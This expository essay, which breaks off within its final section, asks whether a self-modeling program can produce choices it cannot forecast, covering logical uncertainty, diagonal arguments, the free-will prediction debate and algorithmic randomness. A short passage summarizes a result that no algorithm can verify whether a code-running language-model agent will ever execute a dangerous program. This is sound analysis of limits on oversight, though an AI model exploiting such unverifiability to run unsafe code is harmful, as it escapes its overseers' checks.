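# Can a self-modeling AI system generate randomness it cannot predict?

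## What does it mean for a system to be unpredictable to itself?

A self-modeling system is a machine or program that uses a description of itself to forecast what it will do. A simple example is a program that has a copy of its own source code and must forecast whether it will go left or right before it moves. Suppose its only rule is to compute the 87,653rd digit of pi, then go left if the digit is even and right if it is odd. The digit comes from an example in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The program has the whole rule, and nothing outside it can change the answer. But if the forecast is due before the program finishes the calculation, the best it can do is give each direction a 50% chance. A modern computer could calculate this digit in a fraction of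 a second, but a much later digit would take longer.

A self-model is the description a system holds of itself, and a self-prediction is a forecast of its own output made before producing that output. Source code is about as good a self-model as a system could have, and most real ones are much worse. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) traces self-modeling back to a robot that worked out the shape of its own body by moving and sensing the results, then used that model to recover when its structure changed. To get a self-prediction from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, researchers usually describe a situation and ask the model how it would respond. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes self-prediction from introspection, since a model might predict its own answers well without any awareness of how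 it arrives at them. Its predictions might also be poor. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), language models' self-descriptions are largely generic and predict the behavior of other models nearly as well as that of the model giving them.

A system with a self-model that poor will often be wrong about itself, but only because the model is inaccurate. The pi program is more interesting because its self-model has no errors, yet it still cannot predict what it will do.

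### Three meanings of "random"

Whether the program's choice counts as random depends on what the word means, and people use it for at least three different things.

One is physical chance, a probability that exists in the world regardless of what anyone believes. The best candidates come from quantum mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* gives the example of a particle whose spin along a certain axis has a one-half probability of being measured as up and a one-half probability of being measured as down. On the orthodox reading of the theory, no earlier fact about the particle determines the result. Chance in this sense is a feature of the process. A coin placed heads up on a table ends in the same position as a coin that was tossed and landed heads, but only the toss is a candidate for chance.

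"Random" can also mean patternless, which describes the outcomes themselves, however they were produced. The sequence 101010... has equal numbers of ones and zeros but an obvious pattern. The Champernowne sequence consists of the whole numbers in binary, written one after another (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). In the long run, every block of digits appears in it as often as every other block of the same length, yet anyone who knows the recipe can calculate the digit at any position. A stricter test uses the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. If that program is about as long as the string itself, the string has no pattern to exploit. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that this gives an objective sense in which 1001011100 is more random than 0101010101, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.

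Chance and patternlessness can each occur without the other. A fair coin may land heads a hundred times in a row. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a researcher who samples people's incomes by picking everyone whose minute of birth ends in 7. The selection involves no chance, but the sample will be haphazard with respect to income.

The remaining sense is unpredictability to a particular observer. *Randomness is Unpredictability* (Eagle, 2005) illustrates it with the statistician Ronald Fisher's thought experiment about a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and must present them in an order that is random to her. The same order cannot be random to the experimenter, who has to know which cup is which to interpret the results.

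Eagle defines unpredictability relative to a predictor, which has a theory, some evidence about the present state of things, and a limited ability to calculate. The predictor uses these to assign a probability to an event. The event is unpredictable for that predictor if the probability is less than 1, and random if the evidence leaves the probability unchanged. Most forecasting deals with partly predictable events, where the evidence changes the probability but leaves it below 1.

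Eagle claims that all randomness in science is randomness in the observer's sense. This is contentious, and the encyclopedia entry does not treat randomness that way, but the argument here does not depend on it. The observer's sense covers even a coin toss. Simmons (2025) notes in *Heads or Tails* that a coin toss is a causal system in which some starting states make the coin land heads and others make it land tails, and that people call the result random because they toss coins in a way that keeps them from telling those states apart.

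The question of whether a system can generate randomness it cannot predict is about this last sense, because the predictor is the system itself. Chance would make the answer trivially yes. If a program uses a Geiger counter to let radioactive decay pick the direction, neither the program nor anybody else can forecast the choice, but the self-model has played no part in it. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) makes a similar objection to attempts to rescue free will with quantum physics: when a person flips a coin to decide, the coin has determined the decision. Patternlessness doesn't fit the question either. It is a property of strings of choices, so it reveals little about a single one, and it is defined without reference to who is trying to forecast them.

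### What the question leaves open

The claim that a choice is unpredictable has no definite truth value until someone specifies who is predicting it, when, with what information and with how much computing time.

A system could be unpredictable to itself but predictable to another observer. For example, a second computer with a stored table of the digits of pi could report the program's choice at once. Lloyd imagines a human version, in which a machine simulates a person's brain faster than the brain runs and displays the decision before the person has reached it.

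A forecast made after the computation is finished is always right but useless. Eagle notes that any deterministic system trivially computes its own future by running, and that someone with full control over the starting conditions could use a system as a simulator of itself. Eagle calls this prediction by cheating and sets it aside. It seems right to exclude it for self-prediction too, since a program that carries out its entire rule before reporting the result has already made its choice. A real forecast has to come earlier, which normally requires a quicker method than running the whole rule. Lloyd shows that a quicker method does not always exist, using a diagonal argument that constructs a choice contradicting whatever the forecasting method predicts.

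A system may be unable to predict its own choice because it lacks information that more computation can't supply. Suppose a program goes left if a thermometer in the next room shows an even number. The program can't predict its choice from its source code, even with unlimited time, but it can if it reads the thermometer. Designers can also create such a gap inside a system by hiding a number that the choice depends on from the part that makes the forecasts.

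A predictor may also have all the information it needs but too little computing time to use it. The standard example is a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that stretches a short secret input, its seed, into a long run of digits. Finzi and colleagues explain that a strong generator's output looks truly random to every observer who lacks the seed and has only a feasible amount of computing time. An observer with unlimited computing time could take the same digits and try every possible seed until one fitted.

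With these details, we can state the claim about the pi program precisely. Given its source code, no table of digits, and less time than the calculation takes, the program cannot forecast its direction better than fifty-fifty. Changing any of these details may make the claim false.

### How a fixed answer can be uncertain

The pi program's output can be uncertain even though the digit has been fixed all along. Many people's first reaction is that this uncertainty isn't genuine, but Garrabrant and colleagues account for it by distinguishing two ways of being unsure what a known program will output. Empirical uncertainty arises when the input is unknown, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw, and only looking will remove it. Logical uncertainty arises when the input is known but nobody has yet worked out what the program does with it, so it can be removed by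 thinking for longer, without any new observations.

A deterministic program can be in the second condition with respect to its own output because it has not finished computing that output.

Standard probability theory does not allow a reasoner to be uncertain about what follows logically from what it already knows. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then 1+1=2 implies that it is a 7, since a true statement of mathematics follows from anything. So a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2, even before calculating it. The theory describes a reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion from everything it knows, and no physical machine is like that. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a machine can reasonably be expected to go by how often similar statements are true. If it has no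 quick way to work out distant digits of pi, it should assign a probability of about 10 percent to a particular one being a 7 and about 50 percent to its being even.

In a 2020 talk, *What Would I Do?*, Scott Garrabrant observes that the output of a deterministic algorithm is a logical sentence, so any method that assigns probabilities to logical sentences can also assign one to the program's own behavior, such as "this program goes left." The program may then use that probability to make its choice, which leads to some odd results.

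We can also expect this kind of ignorance in any system that models itself, for a more general reason. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts the agents of textbook decision theory, which stand outside their environment and can model it in every detail, with agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent's models have to fit inside the thing they model. The agent usually has room for its own source code, which is short, but not for a list of everything the code will ever do.

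The pi program cannot predict its choice by the time the forecast is due, so the choice is unpredictable to the program in the sense meant here. The skeptic is still right that the choice involves no chance.

### Knowing the odds and knowing the choice

Suppose next that the program's rule is to draw a number between 0 and 1 and go left if the number is below 0.7. By reading this rule, the program can know that its probability of going left is exactly 70 percent, but it does not know which way it will go this time because the number has not been drawn. Language models have much the same structure. Simmons describes them as a probability distribution over the next piece of text, plus a separate function that takes the distribution and a random number and returns one piece.

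Two different abilities could pass for self-prediction. A system might predict the distribution, so that its stated odds match what happens, or it might predict the result of each draw. Schubert (1977), in *Predictability and Randomness*, gives a version of the first standard for good forecasts of binary sequences. When the forecast gives a 1 a 70 percent probability, a 1 should occur in about 70 percent of those cases. A program that always gives this forecast can meet Schubert's standard perfectly and still be wrong three times out of ten if it has to predict each outcome.

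Entropy measures how much room the odds leave for surprise. The surprise of an outcome with probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*) bits, so that rare outcomes count for more, and entropy is the average surprise over all the outcomes. For a choice between left, with probability *p*, and right, this gives

*H* = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)).

| Probability of left | Surprise if left (bits) | Surprise if right (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Success rate of the best guess |
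|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.88 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | (never happens) | 0 | 100% |

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy per toss, the maximum for two outcomes. A 90/10 coin has 0.47, so a record of a thousand tosses would compress to roughly 470 bits. An agent that chooses left over right 70 percent of the time still has 88 percent of a fair coin's unpredictability.

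These figures depend on whose probabilities go into the formula. A program that repeats a cycle of seven lefts followed by three rights also goes left 70 percent of the time. Each move has 0.88 bits of entropy for a forecaster who knows only that frequency, but none for one who has noticed the cycle and kept count.

In game theory, a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each available action instead of settling on one. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, describes flipping a coin to decide what to do as a common feature of everyday life. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, uses the example of a penalty kick in football. The kicker wants to shoot to the side that the goalkeeper leaves open, and the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the ball is going. If either has a predictable habit, the other can exploit it, so the only stable arrangement is for both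 to choose left or right with equal probability.

The kicker doesn't need to keep those odds secret. Icard shows this with rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent who learns the player's probabilities before choosing a move. The player should play each option a third of the time, because the opponent then can't exploit that knowledge. Only the draw has to stay hidden, and only from the opponent. A kicker who tossed a coin in the morning and has known since then to shoot left is as hard to stop as one who decides during the run-up, provided that nothing gives the choice away.

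## Why can no system forecast all of its own choices?

The pi program cannot forecast itself because it runs out of time, and a faster computer would fix that. Other programs cannot forecast themselves no matter how much computing power they have. One example is a program containing a routine that reads any program's source code and predicts, within a fixed time, whether that program will go left or right. The program runs the routine on its own source code and then goes the opposite way, so the forecast is wrong however good the routine is.

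Building an output that differs from a predictor's answer, by consulting the predictor and doing something else, is called diagonalization. Georg Cantor introduced the method in 1891, and Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing used versions of it in the 1930s to prove limits on what mathematics can prove and computers can decide. Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, write the argument in a form that shows where the name comes from. Let *A*(*S*, *i*) be the forecast of what program *S* will output, 0 or 1, when it receives input *i*. Picture a table with a row for every program and a column for every input. Source code is just text, so a program can receive its own code as input, and the cells where this happens form the table's diagonal. Now define a program *R* by

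*R*(*p*) = 1 − *A*(*p*, *p*).

*R* looks up the forecast for a cell on the diagonal and outputs the opposite bit. Because *R* is also a program, it has its own cell on the diagonal, where *R*(*R*) = 1 − *A*(*R*, *R*). The forecast *A*(*R*, *R*) would be correct only if it equaled 1 − *A*(*R*, *R*), which is impossible because it must be 0 or 1.

The forecaster can't succeed by expecting the reversal and reversing its own answer in advance, because the program then reads the reversed answer and does the opposite. Lewis and Richardson observed in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that a predictor may reverse itself any number of times, but the chooser defies its final prediction.

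The forecaster can avoid error only by not answering. Nayakar and Srikanth conclude that *A*(*R*, *R*) must run forever. A forecaster with a deadline could instead return "no forecast", which would keep it from being wrong about the program but leave at least one choice unforecast. The claim is therefore limited to forecasting *all* of a system's choices, because this argument doesn't rule out forecasting most of them correctly.

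Nayakar and Srikanth also infer that free choice needs an "extra-physical" component. Their argument doesn't support this, because *R* is an ordinary program, slightly longer than *A*, and any computer that can run *A* can run *R*.

### How a program can contain its own description

The contrary program has to give the forecaster its complete source code. If it stored that code as text, the stored text would seem to need a copy of itself inside it, which would need another copy, and so on. Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result about what programs can compute, shows that there is a way around this. In the version that Franco and Gershenson (2026) use in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, for any program *m* with two inputs there is a program *m*\* such that

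*m*\*(*x*) = *m*(*m*\*, *x*).

*m*\* does with its own description whatever *m* does with a description it receives. For instance, if *m* prints its first input, *m*\* prints its own code.

The trick is to construct the description instead of storing it. There is an English version:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

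Anyone who follows this instruction prints all of it, because they use the quoted half both as a command and as text to copy.

A program can do the same with a template *T*. Given some text *t*, the template constructs the code of "*T* with *t* built in as its input," then does whatever we like with that code, such as passing it to a forecaster. If we build in *T*'s own text as the input, the resulting program constructs the code of "*T* with *T* built in," which is the program itself. This relies on another standard result, the s-m-n theorem, which guarantees that a program can build a fixed input into another program.

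In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) calculate that a program that uses this kind of self-reference is longer than the forecaster it defeats by at most a constant, which is the same for every forecaster.

### A losing sequence for every predictor

Against a forecaster that works from past behavior, a program doesn't even need its own description. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers a predictor *p* that takes any finite string of 0s and 1s and always returns a guess at the next bit. From *p*, Legg constructs the sequence

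*x*₁ = 1 − *p*(empty string)
*x*₂ = 1 − *p*(*x*₁)
*x*₃ = 1 − *p*(*x*₁*x*₂)

and so on, so that each new bit is the opposite of what *p* guesses from the bits before it. Legg's Lemma 3.3 has two parts. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong, and the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor:

*K*(*x*) < *K*(*p*) + *c*.

Here *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x*, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *p*. To prove this, we can generate the sequence by running the shortest program for *p* in a loop and flipping each answer. The loop and the flip add the same few instructions whatever *p* is.

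Suppose *p* guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie.

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 101010..., an obvious pattern, yet the majority predictor gets every bit wrong. A different predictor, which starts with 0 and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit, gets every bit after the first right. But this second predictor gets every bit of 1111... wrong, while the majority predictor gets every bit of that sequence after the first right.

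Legg proves a general lemma that for each predictor, there is a sequence it fails to predict. However, no computable sequence defeats every predictor, because some predictor can run the program that generates the sequence and so predict every term correctly.

Guessing at random helps a predictor only a little. The program generating the sequence simulates a probabilistic predictor *p* to estimate how likely *p* is to guess 1, then outputs the bit that *p* is less likely to guess. If *p* would guess 1 with a probability of 70 percent, the next bit is 0, and *p* has a 30 percent chance of being right. The best *p* can do is guess each bit half the time, so its success rate never rises significantly above 50 percent, even though the sequence is fixed and computable.

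Forecasters that announce probabilities have a similar problem. Legg credits the statistician Philip Dawid with showing that every statistical forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequence, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen. One way to produce such a sequence is to output 0 whenever the announced probability of a 1 is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so that the events the forecaster calls likely never happen.

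The lemma also limits how good a small forecaster can be. Legg shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of roughly *n* or more, because each predictor fails on some sequence about as simple as itself. A self-modeling system therefore can't have a compact module that forecasts everything a system of its size might do, though a compact module may still forecast what this particular system does. Limits on computing time don't change the result, since flipping a bit takes almost no time.

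### Why a full self-simulation never finishes in time

A system could also try to forecast its choice by simulating itself. Suppose it takes *T* steps to get from its starting state to its choice. A complete simulation must cover all *T* steps, so if each simulated step takes at least one real step, the simulation takes at least *T* steps to run. The system then needs at least one more step to read the result before choosing. That gives *T* ≥ *T* + 1, which is impossible. The same problem can be described as a regress, because the simulated system must run its own simulation, which must contain another, and none of them can finish until the one inside it has. Faster hardware doesn't help, since it speeds up the choice and the simulation equally.

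This argument applies whether or not the system would act as it predicted, but it rules out only forecasting by simulation. A program whose first line is "go left" can forecast its choice by reading that line. The diagonal argument rules out every method of forecasting, but only for systems that do the opposite of what they forecast.

### The dispute over human choice

Philosophers came to these arguments through the question of free will. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács traces the debate to two papers that Karl Popper published in 1950. Popper argued that once a system learns about its predictor, its behavior depends on what the predictor does. The two then form a single system, so the predictor has to predict itself, and Popper argued from Gödel's theorem that this is impossible. According to Takács, Popper concluded that even a world obeying classical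 physics would not be deterministic.

Donald MacKay credited Popper with the basic logical point but drew a milder conclusion. MacKay's *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* describes someone about to choose between porridge and prunes for breakfast. An observer who knows the complete state of the chooser's brain offers a written prediction. Reading it changes the brain, so the prediction is no longer based on the brain's actual state. If the observer adjusts the prediction to allow for this, reading the new version has a different effect, which requires another adjustment, and so on without end. MacKay thought this distinguishes a voluntary act from a sneeze, and that it would hold even if the brain were as mechanical as a clock.

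The regress is less threatening than MacKay makes it sound. MacKay shows that a prediction offered to the chooser is not guaranteed to be right, but it can still be right. Someone who loves porridge may read the prediction "porridge" and eat porridge anyway, in which case the prediction needs no further correction.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to prove something stronger by making the chooser want the prediction to fail. Scriven calls such a person contrapredictive. The chooser is rational, has at least two options and is free to take any of them, and cares more about surprising the predictor than about the difference between the best option and the worst. The chooser also knows what data the predictor has, and can work out what they imply before the choice is due. If the data imply that the chooser will take a certain option, the chooser will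 take another. The data must therefore imply a false prediction or none at all.

In this version, keeping the prediction secret doesn't help the predictor, because the chooser reconstructs it. In Scriven's view, a fully informed predictor can't make a prediction at all: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

Scriven compares defying a prediction with drawing lots. If the chooser picks at random from *n* options, the predictor is right one time in *n*, whereas it is never right if the chooser successfully defies it. If a surprise has value *u*, defiance is therefore worth *u*/*n* more than randomizing. This difference is *u*/2 with two options but only *u*/100 with a hundred, so a chooser with many options loses little by picking at random.

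Scriven argues that a third person who watches the predictor and the chooser can forecast both only if the chooser doesn't want to defy the third person as well, or doesn't know what that person knows. However, a chooser with *n* options can defy at most *n* − 1 predictors who each name a different option, because *n* such predictors would name every option.

Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's proof tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate enough to account for everything the chooser does, and the chooser has to calculate enough to duplicate everything the predictor does. In a simple case, each needs a slightly larger computing budget than the other has, so at most one of them can have enough. If the predictor finishes and the chooser doesn't, the chooser never learns the prediction, and the prediction comes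 true. If the predictor can't finish, it has to guess.

The proof still fails if the chooser has unlimited time. Lewis and Richardson point out that the predictor could then have unlimited time too, and each would wait forever for the other to finish.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for every possible predictor there is some chooser it can't predict, but they reject the claim that some chooser is unpredictable to every possible predictor. Similarly, in Legg's lemma, each predictor fails on some sequence, but no computable sequence defeats all predictors. When a system predicts itself, the part that chooses has an advantage over the part that forecasts. The forecast has to come before the choice, so the choosing part can wait for the finished forecast and then needs only one more step to do the opposite. Lewis and Richardson's objection therefore defeats Scriven's claim about human beings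 but doesn't apply to the contrary program.

### Sealed forecasts and obedient agents

The contrary program can defy only a forecast that it reads. MacKay accepted that if the brain is deterministic, an observer with complete information and unlimited powers of calculation could forecast the breakfast choice correctly, as long as they kept the forecast to themselves. An outsider can likewise forecast the contrary program by running a copy. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) sets aside the differences between observers and asks how good the best possible predictions could be, given the laws of physics and the need to leave the system intact. By that standard, the contrary program is predictable.

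An example that Takács adapts from the philosopher Richard Holton shows that a predictor can fail even when it knows what will happen. A superintelligent computer must forecast whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon, and it must answer by pressing a red or a blue button at 11:59. A simple circuit detects which button it presses and lights the other bulb. The computer's answer is therefore always wrong, although it knows exactly how the circuit works. Suppose it can also write a forecast on a piece of paper that the circuit can't detect. If it presses blue and writes "red," the written forecast will be correct. The computer knew which bulb would light, but the rules kept it from giving the correct answer with the button.

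The same arrangement is possible inside a single system. One module forecasts the choice, and the choosing part reads that forecast and follows a rule to choose something different. Another module uses the forecast and the rule to work out the actual choice, then records it where the choosing part can't read it. The system then holds a correct forecast of its own choice before making it.

Many systems can be forecast correctly even if they read the forecast before choosing. A deterministic system that reads a forecast of "left" or "right" and then chooses between the two can follow only four rules: always choose left, always choose right, match the forecast, or do the opposite. Only the last rule makes every forecast wrong.

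| Rule | Choice after "left" | Choice after "right" | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | left | left | "left" |
| Always go right | right | right | "right" |
| Do what the forecast is | left | right | both |
| Do the opposite | right | left | none |

Only the last rule makes a correct forecast impossible. An agent that does what it forecasts is always right, but this is less impressive than it looks, because making the forecast amounts to making the choice, and either forecast would have come true.

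A system with more than two options can make its own forecasts wrong without trying to. A guard who always checks the gate after the forecasted one does this, as does any rule that maps every forecast to a different action. The diagonal argument proves only that such rules exist, not how common they are. A later section covers what happens when an agent uses this trick as a source of randomness.

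A forecast of a quantity can more easily remain correct after people read it. Scriven discusses the economist Herbert Simon's result that a pollster can sometimes publish an exact vote share that comes true even though voters react to it. If the actual share varies smoothly with the published one, some published figure must match the result it produces. In Scriven's counterexample, the reaction jumps suddenly. A candidate would get 55 percent, but a tenth of the electorate deserts as soon as a poll shows the candidate winning. Any published figure above 50 percent produces a result of 45 percent, and any other figure produces 55, so no published figure can be right.

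Takács argues that self-prediction is impossible even where sealed predictions of others succeed, because becoming aware of its own forecast changes an agent's brain, so the forecast describes an agent that no longer exists. Any physical predictor that stores its results does change in the process. But a changed brain may still make the same choice, as with the porridge lover, and Takács writes only that awareness *may* make the forecast obsolete. This is a reason to distrust self-forecasts in general, but it doesn't show that they always fail.

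### What the recent impossibility results assume

David Wolpert generalized the diagonal argument to abstract devices that infer facts about the world they belong to. Wani and colleagues summarize his result as showing that any finite inference device can end up in a physical situation that forces a contradiction with its own prediction. Their 2026 paper proposes a laboratory experiment based on this result. A controller asks a predictor which of two detectors will register a single photon, then adjusts the apparatus to send the photon to the other one. In the ideal case, the controller's setting fully determines where the photon goes, so the predictor's failure does not depend on quantum chance, and an ordinary computer could defeat it in the same way.

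This mainly adds to the older argument a fixed time limit for the predictor and a bound on the size of the experiment that defeats it. If the time limit grows only polynomially with the predictor's length, so does the size of the experiment. Guessing at random doesn't work even half the time here, because the controller reads the guess that the predictor actually made. Legg's sequence depends only on the odds of each guess, so a random guesser could still be right half the time against it.

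The result holds only if the predictor receives the experiment's description and the controls receive the predictor's answer during the same run. Wani and colleagues call a system "Gödel-safe" if it blocks this path. Such a system may log its self-forecast or use it to set up a later run, but it can't act on it during the current one. They point out that existing systems for correcting errors in quantum computers meet this condition, because the programs that choose the corrections receive measurement data and never their own code. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so a predictor that fails on the one experiment built to defeat it might do very well on everything else.

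Franco and Gershenson reach an impossibility result that does not require an agent to defy a forecast. They consider agents that combine a language model with a computer it can run programs on, and ask whether an algorithm could predict if such an agent will ever run a dangerous program. Their example is an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Forecasting this agent means working out whether the first program finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every program, so no algorithm, inside the agent or outside it, can forecast all agents of this kind.

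This depends on the computer having unlimited time and memory. When both are finite, Franco and Gershenson show that the question has a computable answer, but finding it is PSPACE-complete, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The known methods for such problems can take exponentially long in the worst case, so the obstacle for a real machine is computing time, as it was for the pi program.

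Even a system that accepts it can't forecast everything might hope to know how far ahead its forecasts are good. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that it can't always know this either. In a chaotic environment, a small measurement error *ε* grows exponentially, at a rate *λ*. A forecast stays within a tolerance *δ* only up to about

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*δ*/(*Cε*)),

where *C* is a constant. Measurements a thousand times more precise extend this horizon by only about 6.9/*λ*. Ganguly sketches a proof that no consistent formal reasoner can compute its true horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. The word "arbitrary" is essential, since for a single environment with known constants the formula already gives an estimate. The horizon also concerns forecasts of the surroundings, so it limits a system's knowledge of its own choices only when those choices depend on what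 the surroundings do.

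## Can a program's output be random relative to the program itself?

A program that does the opposite of what a forecaster predicts makes that forecaster wrong every time, but its choices need not look random to anyone else. Against the majority predictor, the rule in Legg's lemma produced 101010..., which almost any other predictor could continue. A random sequence of choices should defeat every forecaster of some broad kind, and the theory of algorithmic randomness makes this idea precise. The theory concerns infinite sequences of bits and isn't useful for a single choice, so we imagine a program that chooses forever and writes 0 for left and 1 for right.

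Whether a program's output can be random relative to the program itself depends on how much time forecasters have to compute. If they can run the program for as long as it takes, the output is never random to all of them. If they have a time limit and the program doesn't, the output can be random to every forecaster that stays within the limit, including those with the program's source code.

### Sequences that no program can shorten

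In Legg's lemma, *K*(*x*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the string *x*, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program can always contain the whole string, so *K*(*x*) is never much greater than the string's length, but it can be much smaller. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a string in which every second bit is 0. A program that prints it has to contain only the other bits, so the string's complexity is at most about half its length.

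Most strings cannot be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter.

An infinite sequence *A* is incompressible if there is a constant *c* such that, for every *n*,

*K*(first *n* bits of *A*) ≥ *n* − *c*.

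A program that prints the beginning of the sequence is at most *c* bits shorter than the part it prints, however long that part is. *On Resource-bounded versions of the van Lambalgen theorem* (Chakraborty, Nandakumar and Shukla, 2018) uses this definition with the added condition that no program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where each program ends.

Mathematicians call these sequences Martin-Löf random, after Per Martin-Löf, who arrived at them in 1966 through statistical tests. *Subcomputable Schnorr Randomness* (Sureson, 2016) gives the definition. A test is a list of conditions. A program must be able to enumerate the sequences that meet each condition, and coin flips must meet the *n*th condition with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if it meets every condition. For example, the *n*th condition might be that the first *n* even-numbered bits are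 all 0. A sequence whose even-numbered bits are all 0 meets every condition, so it fails. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every such test.

### Betting on the next bit

Incompressibility doesn't mention forecasting, but an equivalent definition does. Suppose a bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets at even odds on each bit before seeing it. A martingale is a function *d* that gives the bettor's capital *d*(*w*) after any string of bits *w*, and it must satisfy

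*d*(*w*) = (*d*(*w*0) + *d*(*w*1)) / 2.

The bettor's current capital is the average of what it would have after a 0 and what it would have after a 1, so the game favors neither side. *Polynomial-Time Random Oracles and Separating Complexity Classes* (Hitchcock, Sekoni and Shafei, 2018) describes the bettor as dividing all its capital between the two outcomes. The money on the correct bit doubles and the rest is lost. A bettor that puts three quarters of its capital on 1 ends the round with 1.5 times its capital after a 1 and half its capital after a 0. Staking half its capital on 1 and keeping the other half would give the same result.

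A martingale succeeds on a sequence if its capital eventually passes every bound, even if it falls back in between. A lemma proved in *Resource-Bounded Measure* (Lutz, 2011) implies that if the bits come from a fair coin, a martingale starting with 1 unit has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever reaching 1,000. This maximum chance shrinks toward zero as the target rises, so the chance of passing every bound is zero.

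A sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no effective martingale succeeds on it. Here "effective" means that a program can approach *d*(*w*) from below, though there may be no way to compute how close the approximation is. If we allow only martingales that a program can compute outright, we get a weaker property called computable randomness, which more sequences satisfy.

Schubert shows why betting, forecasting and compression lead to the same definition of randomness. If a forecaster gave the first *n* bits *x* a probability of *p*(*x*), a bettor who divides its money according to those forecasts multiplies it by 2ⁿ*p*(*x*). Schubert calls the logarithm of this factor, *n* + log₂ *p*(*x*), the redundancy of *x*. A code built from the forecasts would save roughly that many bits. For example, a forecaster that gives 70 percent to every bit that actually occurs multiplies the bettor's money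 by 1.4 each round and saves log₂ 1.4, or about 0.485 bits, per bit, which adds up to about 485 bits over a thousand. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if and only if its redundancy stays bounded for every effective predictor.

### A bettor that can run the program

Let *X* be a program together with any data it uses. A bettor that has *X* can compute the next bit of the output and stake everything on it. Its capital is

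*d*(*w*) = 2ⁿ if *w* is the first *n* bits of the output, and 0 otherwise.

This meets the fairness condition. As long as *w* matches the output, one continuation gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ and the other gives 0, which average to 2ⁿ. If *w* doesn't match, all three values are 0. The bettor doubles its money at every bit and has more than a million units after twenty. So nothing computed from *X* is random relative to *X*.

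Compression gives the same verdict. To print the first *n* bits of the output, we need only *X* and the number *n*. When *X* is finite, this means that

*K*(first *n* bits) ≤ |*X*| + 2 log₂ *n* + *c*,

where |*X*| is the length of *X* in bits. A million bits of output therefore need about 40 bits beyond the program and a constant.

Adding real randomness to *X* doesn't change this. Suppose *X* includes an endless record of coin tosses, and the program outputs the opposite of each toss. The output is random to anyone without the record, but a bettor with the record still doubles its money every round.

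This is consistent with the contrary program, which falsifies the predictions of only the forecaster it calls. The winning bettor is outside the program and runs all of it, including the forecaster.

The winning bettor needs at least enough time to run the program. A time limit can take this away from it.

### Two bettors and a sequence that ruins both

In a case small enough to work by hand, two bettors wager on the bits a program outputs, each starting with 1 unit of capital. Bettor 1 stakes half its capital on 1 in every round. Bettor 2 sits out the first round, then stakes half its capital each round on a repeat of the last bit. The program can compute both bettors' stakes, and it outputs 0 unless that would raise their combined capital, in which case it outputs 1.

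| Round | Total if 0 | Total if 1 | Bit chosen | Bettor 1 | Bettor 2 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 2.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| 2 | 1.750 | 1.250 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1.875 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.688 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.563 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.469 | 1 | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.469 |
| 6 | 0.234 | 0.703 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.234 |

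The rule can always find a suitable bit. Both bettors obey the fairness condition, so in every row the totals for 0 and 1 average to the previous total and can't both be above it.

Bettor 1 wins in round 2 and bettor 2 wins in round 4, but each time the other bettor loses more than the winner gains. After six rounds, their combined capital has fallen from 2 to about 0.23.

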